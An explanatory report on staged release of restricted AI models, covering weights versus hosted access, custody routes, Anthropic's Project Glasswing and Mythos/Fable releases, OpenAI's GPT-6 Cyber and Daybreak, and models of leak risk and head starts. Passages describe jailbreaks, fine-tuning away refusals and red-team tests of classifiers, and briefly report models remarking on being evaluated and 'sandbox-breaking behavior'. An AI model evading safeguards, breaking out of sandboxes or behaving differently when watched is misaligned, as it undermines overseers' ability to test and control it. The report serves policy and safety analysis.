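# Staged release of restricted AI models through partners and deployers

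## What is passed on in a staged release, and who holds it along the way?

In a staged release, the developer of an AI model gives it to successively wider groups and decides before each expansion whether to continue. Developers do this with models that they or a government consider too dangerous or too valuable to release to everyone at once. The first group may be a handful of companies, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the next a larger set of vetted customers, and the last the general public. A release can also stop permanently at an early stage. A restricted model is one that only chosen parties may use or hold. The conditions for releasing it to a wider group are called a stage gate.

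At each stage, the developer can either let a partner query the model or give the partner a copy of it. The developer can withdraw query access later, but it mostly can't take back a copy.

### Weights, access and custody

A large language model is a set of files made up mostly of weights, which are long lists of numbers, often many billions of them. The weights determine which output the model produces for a given input, and training on many examples sets their values, according to *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of a 2024 report on the release of such files by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips, turns the user's text into numbers, and uses the weights to calculate an answer from them. Running a model this way, called inference, costs far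 less than training it, so anyone who copies the files gets the result of the training without paying for it.

Access means being able to send requests to the model and get answers back, through a web page or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Custody means physical or technical control over a copy of the weights, whether or not the holder can read it. A courier with a locked case has custody of the papers inside but can't read them, and some of the arrangements below try to put a partner in the same position.

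Whoever runs a hosted model can easily withdraw access to it, because every new answer has to be computed on machines they control. The user then keeps only the old answers. Someone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model on any suitable hardware they own or rent, and nothing in the file makes it report back. According to NTIA, developers who publish weights give up both control over their users and the ability to monitor them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights come with "no undo button". A distribution site can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can still pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party can shut off.

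Both works are about weights that anyone may download. A single licensee with a readable copy can do the same things with it, except that the developer knows whom to sue. It is doubtful how much that helps. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use although the licence explicitly forbade it, and NTIA also calls licence restrictions hard to enforce. The holder of a copy can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data) to remove the refusals that the developer built in. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes remove these refusals by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

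However, NTIA notes that very large models usually need a commercial data centre to run, so legal demands are more likely to work against them than against small models that fit on a laptop. This matters here because restricted models tend to be large. Keeping the weights in-house also does not prevent misuse. Users can talk a hosted model out of its safeguards ("jailbreaking"), or weaken them by fine-tuning through the API where the developer offers that. Hosted access lets the developer stop misuse once somebody has noticed it, which is of little help if nobody is monitoring use.

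### Between closed and open

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, another chapter of the 2024 report, defines the two standard terms for arrangements between no outside access and access for everyone. Both are among the policy options the US government might impose on developers. Structured access determines who can perform which tasks with a model, such as inference, fine-tuning and use in third-party applications. For example, a hospital might have permission to ask the model questions, a university laboratory to fine-tune it, and a software firm to build it into a product. Staged release grants progressively wider access over time, while the developer evaluates the risks and effects that appear after deployment. A developer can combine the two, since a new stage may admit more people or let the same people do more.

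NTIA is not entirely consistent about what widens in a staged release. Its chapter on restrictions describes a widening circle of people, while its chapter on weights describes information and components coming out gradually, so that risks at one stage have time to become apparent before the next. If only the circle of people widens, the release can end with the whole public having access and no outsider having custody of the model. If components come out in stages, the natural end point is publication of the weights, which is how some people who advised the agency understood it. NTIA quotes a comment from Anthony Barrett, who urged developers planning a downloadable model to begin with a period of secured or structured access, and to hold the weights back until enough time had passed without substantial harm. On how long that should be, NTIA cites an estimate that serious research on a model's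 social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

It is tempting to picture all this as a line with a fully closed model at one end, an openly downloadable one at the other, and restricted release in between. The picture will do for a first orientation. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, object that it suggests too much order, as if each step towards openness added a bit more usefulness and a bit more risk. They break an access decision into three parts:

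- the aspect of the model on offer (its outputs, weights, code or training data);
- the style of access (sampling answers, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying);
- the group that receives it (the developer's own staff, governments and their AI safety institutes, auditors and industry partners, researchers, or the public).

Under this scheme, "we gave it to partners" is only a third of a full description. A partner who is allowed to sample answers and an auditor who is allowed to inspect the weights have different kinds of access, so they can do different things and cause different harm. A user may also be able to work out facts about one component by querying another.

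The paper is a call for research and contains no measurements, and Kembery and colleagues say that evidence on the risks and benefits of particular styles of access is generally lacking. Still, two of their proposals bear directly on staged release. They want companies to publish their stage gates, meaning the criteria by which they will widen access, narrow it again, or not release at all. They also want governments to consider people who lose access after coming to depend on it, since revoking access is technically easy but causes problems for anyone who has built a product on the model.

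Restricting a model also has drawbacks from the start. NTIA lists reduced transparency and slower research on safety and bias among them, and Kembery and colleagues add that granting access too cautiously can concentrate power in the few organisations that have it.

### Six routes from developer to user

A restricted model can reach its users by at least six routes. They differ in who can read the weights, who holds the cryptographic keys that unlock a stored copy, who sees the logs of requests and answers, and who can cut off access. The host is the organisation whose machines run the weights.

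| Route | Who can read the weights | Who holds the keys | Who sees the logs | Who can cut access off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Weights on a cloud partner's machines | Developer; host has custody, and its internal controls decide which staff could read them | Host, for the copy it runs | Host and its customer; developer only if the terms allow | Host directly; developer through its contract with the host |
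| Encrypted weights in a customer's data centre | Developer, and the approved program while it runs | A key-release service, on terms the developer accepts | Customer | Developer, by refusing the next key; customer, by switching off |
| Copyable weights under licence | Developer and licensee | Licensee, for its own copy | Licensee | Nobody by technical means; developer can end the licence and sue |
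| Weights installed at a government site (Los Alamos) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; the laboratory runs the machine |
| Access for contractors and evaluators | Developer; the outsider too, if the task requires the weights | Developer, unless it hands over a copy | Developer, for work on its own systems | Developer, except for files the outsider has copied |

These entries are not equally well founded. Those for developer-hosted access, licensed copies and contractors mostly follow from who runs the machine, and a contract can change them. Strictly speaking, a developer that rents its servers from a cloud company belongs in the second row rather than the first.

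Amazon Web Services (AWS) has documented the cloud route for Bedrock, its service that gives customers access to models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each developer delivers its model to AWS, and Bedrock then makes a full copy of the developer's software in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one per developer in each region. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it gives up custody of a working copy and any direct view of how people use it.

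The encrypted route comes from a design published by NVIDIA, the chip maker. The weights arrive encrypted, and the key follows only after the hardware has proved which software it is running. NVIDIA says that hosted access protects the developer's property, open weights protect the customer's data, and this design protects both. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so this claim still needs to be tested.

The government route has one well-known example. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that it would move to a classified network and share with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that Venado was on the classified network and running OpenAI's o3 model. These facts come from the laboratory itself, but the best-known detail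 comes from Joshua Keating, who reported it after a visit in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. He wrote that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights. The laboratory mentions no briefcases in either announcement, but its use of the word "install" is consistent with his account, as is his statement that its computers have no connection to the wider internet.

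Neither announcement covers who holds the keys, who reads the logs, or whether OpenAI can switch the model off. OpenAI presumably can't do so remotely, because the machine is cut off from the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI researchers with security clearance would review selected uses and advise on safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* mentions that Microsoft also had a part in the deployment, which adds another organisation to the chain.

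Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports that in its later agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI insisted on cloud-only deployment, with safeguards that it runs and updates itself. OpenAI argued that this made its limits on use easier to enforce. If the argument is right, an installation like the one at Los Alamos leaves the developer less able to enforce its limits, whatever the contract says.

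Contractors and evaluators are the least documented group. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues criticized research on access for concentrating on the public and neglecting third parties, safety institutes and governments. They identify auditors as having their own needs but do not discuss keys, logs or how to cut off their access. An evaluator who only sends test requests is in much the same position as any other user of hosted access, while one who must inspect or modify the weights may be closer to a licensee.

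### One request, four organisations

In an invented example, an employee on a bank's security team pastes part of the bank's payment software into a code-checking tool and asks where the code is weak. A software vendor sells the tool and rents the model behind it from a cloud host, which runs the model from weights that the developer delivered. The example assumes that the host works as AWS does and treats the model as AWS treats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

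The bank decides who on its staff may log in and what they may paste. It knows the employee's name and can see the question. It can't see the instructions that the vendor adds to the question, and it may not know which model is answering unless the vendor tells it.

The vendor is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product. It writes those instructions, chooses the model, and sends the whole package to the host under its own account. It sees both the question and the answer, and it can keep detailed records of them. AWS's *Security*, written for firms that build such tools with an AWS application kit, describes a "verbose mode" for keeping such records. The vendor knows nothing about the employee beyond what the bank's login passes on, and it does not see the weights.

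The host first checks the vendor's data retention setting. AWS's *Data retention* describes a scale of permissions, from keeping nothing, through keeping data under the model's default policy, to letting AWS staff read it. Each model requires a minimum setting. Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, require permission for human review, so the request fails if the vendor has set anything lower. Otherwise, the host runs the model, returns the answer, and keeps the question and answer for up to 30 days, during which its staff may read them. It may store them in another region if the vendor has allowed requests to run there. The host has the text as well as custody of the weights. But because the request came from the vendor's account, the host can't tell which of the vendor's customers or their employees sent it unless the vendor included that information.

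The developer trained the model and made human review a condition of using it, but the host's staff carry out that review. For Claude models, the developer also decides which customers may be exempt from data retention. It does not receive the questions or answers and has no access to the host's logs.

The consent in this chain is also odd. The vendor owns the account, so it is the one that turns on human review, and by doing so it agrees that people at the host may read the bank's payment code. The vendor can limit this permission to a single project. The bank has no such setting and would have to check what its contract with the vendor says about review.

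A change in the terms of service can also determine whether a developer can find out what people are doing with its model, even if the weights stay on the same machines. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let Bedrock share requests and answers with the developer, and some models required it. AWS now labels that setting a legacy one and states that it shares nothing with developers.

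Suppose the employee intends to rob the bank. The bank can close that person's login. The vendor can drop the bank as a customer, and the host can block the vendor, which would also cut off all the vendor's other customers. Unless its contract gives it a narrower option, the developer can only withdraw the model from the host altogether. To stop just this employee, the developer would first have to hear of the request from the host. The host would have to ask the vendor who sent it, and the vendor would have to ask the bank.

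## How are the stages set, and what does the delay buy?

A developer can vary at least four things between stages: the size of the model, who receives it, its safeguards, and the tasks it will carry out. Most releases vary more than one. Each kind of change requires different evidence before the next step, and a developer can undo some of these steps but not others.

### Smaller models first

OpenAI made the term "staged release" familiar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. In February it described a version with 1.5 billion parameters but published only one with 124 million, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this as the standard example of a developer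 using time as a policy tool.

The condition for each step was loose. OpenAI wanted to study the published versions and look for misuse between releases, and in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two graduate students at Brown University had published their own reproduction of the full-size model, so the last few months of delay kept little from the public.

OpenAI released weights at every step, so it could halt later releases but not withdraw earlier ones. Staged release also depends on small versions giving some warning of what the large one will do. That is plausible for fake news, but much less so for an ability that may appear only in the largest version, such as breaking into computer systems.

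### Chosen recipients first

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected recipients. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme on 7 April, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted the organisations behind critical software to search their own code first.

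The launch partners were three large cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Cisco, Apple, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners could send requests through Anthropic's API or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the launch partners also hosted the model.

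Anthropic did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public. It could release later models of the same class publicly once it had safeguards that detected and blocked their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, halfway through the 90 days, conceded that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Six days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made "swift progress" on the safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It also repeated that neither Anthropic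 nor any other developer it knew of had yet developed the safeguards for general access. The public release came a week later.

Organisations added in the June expansion had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

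### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers covered most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, because Anthropic preferred to release early with broad safeguards rather than later with narrow ones.

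With this kind of staging, the check before release has to test the safeguards more than the model. Anthropic had a fair amount of evidence that the safeguards worked. Outside testers it paid to find weaknesses spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. One external partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and the cyber evaluations in which Fable made no progress did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

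Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale, and it requires 30-day data retention partly for this purpose. The tests are decent evidence of how well the safeguards resist an attacker who gives up after a few hours, but weaker evidence of how well they resist a well-funded group that can keep trying for months.

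Anthropic said it had yet to develop the safeguards, then said only a week later that they were robust enough. The last tests may have finished in that week, and Bloomberg's report suggests that the work was well advanced in late May. But Anthropic judged the safeguards itself and announced no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether they reached the standard or Anthropic lowered it.

Anthropic has since added steps between the two versions. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a product in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code in the background and returns only a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't prompt the model directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of access for vetted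 security teams, and Glasswing members moved into one of them. The public version has also become less strict. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic calls the newer model's safeguards equally robust.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, in a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3% of them, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted organisations. On this task at least, only the safeguards, including the classifiers, kept the public from using a model as strong as the restricted one.

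Staging seems most useful when a model is much more capable than the last and its safeguards are unproven. It may add little if a developer has tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities, left a margin for whatever its tests missed, and made misuse difficult through monitoring and robust safeguards. The developer would then learn little from a narrow first stage, especially since most new models improve only slightly on models that are already public. But this depends on the developer doing all of it well, and in May 2026 Anthropic's view was that nobody had good enough safeguards. Mythos Preview was also a large improvement. When Mozilla tested it on its Firefox browser, it found 271 vulnerabilities in one version, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

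### Particular capabilities held back

OpenAI restricted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by capability. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported that the model was released in early September, a month after a pause for triggering safety protocols. Shortly before the release, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level for cyber risk in its safety framework, and announced that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests but handles their other work.

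Vetted customers can get more access through Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access programme. Its Blue tier is for defenders, and its Red tier is for authorised offensive work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports a test of remote attacks in which Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released to some Red customers on 5 November, completed 95%.

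CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is releasing the model to selected Red customers first and to all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks". On the same day, OpenAI opened its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to every Red customer. The newest model goes to a small group while its predecessor goes to a larger one, so customers outside the small group stay about one model behind.

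OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. In OpenAI's tests, it left services outside that scope alone 99.93% of the time, against 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Dragos, a firm that secures industrial systems, tried Daybreak Red models in a mock power plant, where GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays. OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards. A high scope score means that the model stays within the limits a customer sets, which is little help if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI has to address that risk separately, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) lists stricter identity and account security requirements among the new safeguards.

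### A model stage gate

The conditions for widening access in these releases were mostly judgements and dates. The table below sketches a possible published gate of the kind Kembery and colleagues ask for. The example is a restricted cyber model whose developer may want to expand access from 50 partners to 200. All the thresholds are invented.

| Part of the gate | What the developer settles before the stage opens |
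|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Every partner has passed a security check and named the staff who will use the model. The developer has tested the model's dangerous abilities and can cut off any one partner within an hour. |
| Evidence to gather | Flaws found, confirmed, reported and fixed, with dates; use by unapproved people; successful jailbreaks; harmless requests blocked; the progress of rival and open models. |
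| Grounds for widening | Partners have fixed at least half of the serious flaws that they confirmed in the first 60 days. Outside testers have had a month and found no universal jailbreak. The developer has explained every suspicious login. |
| Grounds for holding | Maintainers receive reports faster than they can fix the flaws, or an important test is late or inconclusive. |
| Grounds for going back | An outsider has used the model, or testers have found a jailbreak that the developer can't close within a week. |
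| Who decides | A named executive proposes the step. A person or body with no stake in the launch date can veto it. Both publish their reasons. |

Under the holding condition, a developer might admit more partners that repair their own code and pause admission of those that mostly search code somebody else has to repair.

A developer can reverse the release of a hosted model. Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government ordered it to suspend them, which considerably inconvenienced customers. A milder step for a model that is already public would be to tighten its classifiers again.

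The decision to move to the next stage should also take into account what happens during the current one, since tests before release may become less reliable. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often than any other recent Claude model produced remarks about possibly being under evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

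Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three candidates for deciding a model's tier. Developers can decide quickly, but without independent verification. Regulators have authority but are slow and make coarse distinctions. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would certify each model's tier from published tests. They would judge a model on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest result would determine the tier.

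That is a proposal, and such a body would have to move quickly to keep up with a developer that goes from lacking safeguards to a public release in a week. In practice, developers have made the decisions, with some government involvement. Anthropic consulted the US government about expanding access to Mythos. A government can also ask for a narrow first stage, as one did for the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

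### What another partner costs

Each new partner gives outsiders another way to get access. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 0.5% chance each month of leaking access to someone unapproved, and that these chances are independent. The chance that one partner gets through a month without a leak is then 0.995, and the chance that no partner leaks over the whole period is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of partners times the number of months.

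If each partner has a 0.5% risk of an incident each month, the chance that twelve partners go four months without one is about 79% (0.995^48, for 48 partner-months). That chance falls to 37% with 50 partners and to about 2% with 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after June. To get back to 79% with 50 partners, the developer would have to cut each partner's monthly risk from 0.5% to about 0.12%.

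The 0.5% figure is made up, and leaks probably come in clusters rather than independently, because partners share contractors, cloud hosts and login systems. For the same average risk per partner, clustering raises the chance of a period with no leaks, but when leaks do happen, more partners tend to leak at once. Later partners may also be less secure than the first ones, which included several of the world's largest technology companies.

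A leak of hosted access is less serious than a leak of weights, but people without authorisation did use Mythos Preview. The developer has to weigh this risk against the number of flaws that the extra partners would find and fix.

### Did the head start lead to repairs?

A head start works only if defenders find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed before attackers have a comparable model. Finding the flaws went well. Anthropic reported in its May update that after one month its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of the web, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

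Fixing went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The May figures in the table below come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The later figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger of findings. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities.

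| Open-source findings | By 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers, not withdrawn | 1,596 | about 2,300 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

Most of the findings that drop out do so before a maintainer sees them, because people first have to confirm each one. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious ones.

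Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported by then. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing them had barely begun, and that it was probably missing some fixes. It also admitted that it was adding to the load of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. By the time Garrity looked, the 90-day period was largely no longer an excuse. The ledger showed that maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws reported to them, and even the dashboard's higher figure was under a fifth.

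Garrity also disputes how serious the findings are. Among the flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the partners' total of 10,000 depends on similar ratings, it may also be too high. Garrity's company sells competing analysis of the same subject, but anyone can check the discrepancy between the ledger and the dashboard.

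In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier complains that almost nothing got patched and that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence available in May was against him on that last point, since the UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. His complaint about the data is stronger. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of a flaw until there is a patch, but that doesn't justify inconsistent totals.

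These figures leave out partners' repairs to their own software, which were the main purpose of the programme. An owner can fix its code without waiting for a volunteer, and Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws mentioned above. These repairs are the part of Glasswing that most likely worked, but they have the least public evidence because Anthropic's May update gives no total for them.

According to the same update, companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious. Still, this suggests that owning the code matters a great deal for getting it fixed, perhaps more than having the restricted model.

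Patches also have to reach users, and many organisations install them late. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

Firefox is the best example of what happens over several rounds. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each successive Claude model had left fewer and subtler bugs to find, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla had been working on the browser with Anthropic all year and was probably as well placed as any defender to use a head start. That work made Firefox safer,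 but each stronger model still found further flaws.

### How long the lead lasts

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar strength would have appeared between August and November 2026. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so from then on the restriction would mostly limit people who follow rules. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers with modified open models.

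Commey models the complaint mathematically, comparing four policies: controlled access, a "defender-first" window followed by public release of the weights, immediate release of the weights with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. In the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders who are shut out look for a substitute, which they may build, steal, distil, buy through a middleman or get from a rival developer. Opportunistic attackers don't do this, and mostly act when access is easy.

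Commey assumes that substitutes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. He also assumes that adversaries and defenders wait independently, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that the developer keeps to its announced timetable. In his illustrative baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries, who wait a little over a year on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months.

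Commey finds that restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Release only helps those who still lack a substitute, and a group that finds substitutes at rate λ still lacks one after t years with probability e^(−λt). At the baseline rates, release after one year would on average give adversaries 39% of the model's usefulness and defenders 50%, if the model is equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers would get nearly all of it, because they would hardly ever have found a substitute. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that release is better whenever adversaries find substitutes quickly.

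He also derives the chance that a head start succeeds, meaning that a chosen partner has its protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If partners deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the partner finishes before the adversary, and the second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes. A longer window raises only the second, so it helps only up to a point. In one of Commey's examples, partners take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one does hardly any better. At his baseline, where partners need just under five months, the best window succeeds about 72% of the time.

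The UK institute's estimate makes the outlook worse. Taking its midpoint of five and a half months as the adversary's average wait gives λ of about 2.2. Partners who need just under five months would then finish repairs first 53% of the time, even with an endless window, and partners who need a year would do so 31% of the time. These figures are rough because a lag between models is not the same as an attacker's wait, which theft or resold access could shorten. They still highlight the speed of repair, which was also Glasswing's weak point.

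Commey ranks the options overall by adding up their benefits and harms over time and including a one-off penalty for weights that cannot be recalled once released. In the baseline case, a defender-first window of about 1.7 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of immediate release with default safeguards. Controlled access is third, and minimally restricted release is a distant fourth.

He then varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Controlled access did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

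Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins 7.7% of the time, and with wider ones, 32.3%. The model also leaves out leaks from the chosen partners, which would count against the defender-first window, and substitutes that other defenders find during the window. It doesn't fit Anthropic's release very well either. Fable 5 is hosted, like controlled access in the model, but anyone can use it, and Anthropic never published its weights. The model is most useful as a list of things to measure before choosing a policy, starting with how long each group would need to find a substitute.

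### Who waits, and who chooses

In June, when about 200 organisations had Mythos, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Those without access depended on the chosen partners to fix software that both used, or on weaker public models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

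The choice of partners also affects competition. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and in August Anthropic began working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. A small security firm without access may struggle to match them, even with good staff. This is the concentration of power that Kembery and colleagues warned about, although any first stage would probably favour somebody. It is defensible to choose the organisations whose software most people depend on, but these tend to be large already.

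Both companies have since widened access. OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals, and in August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund that pays for open-source projects to use Claude. Since October, any security team has been able to apply to Anthropic's verification programme for the tier that suits its work, though Anthropic still decides on the applications. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might be the best place for such projects in the medium term.

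## How are partners and users vetted, and how do outsiders still get in?

Before giving anyone a restricted model, a developer checks who is asking and why. It then has to make sure that only approved people use the model, which has proved harder. Bloomberg reported that outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's contractors on the day Anthropic announced the model.

### Two trusted access programmes

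A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities, or looser safeguards, that other customers don't get. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described an early version, introduced with Claude Opus 4. The model's classifiers blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons that sometimes overlaps with legitimate scientific work. Anthropic therefore offered exemptions from particular classifiers to organisations it already had a relationship with. It checked that each organisation was genuine and had basic security and a record of following the usage policy. It continued to monitor exempt users and reserved the right to switch the classifiers back on.

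Relying on existing relationships works well when few organisations want an exemption, but it doesn't help with thousands of security teams the developer has never dealt with. For cybersecurity, both Anthropic and OpenAI now accept applications from people they have no relationship with. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later added stricter levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. The table compares it with the current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

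| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Open to organisations only | Red Team Access (up to 75 users) and Specialized Access (up to 25) | Daybreak Red, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| What approval unlocks | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models at every tier; higher tiers permit riskier work | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest ones too, and specialised cyber models |
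| Logging | Data retention required; people review automated safety flags. Organisations with an exemption can use zero retention for internal work | Approval brings no exemption from data retention; customers have to request one separately |
| Use on behalf of customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Prohibited, except through a separate partner programme |

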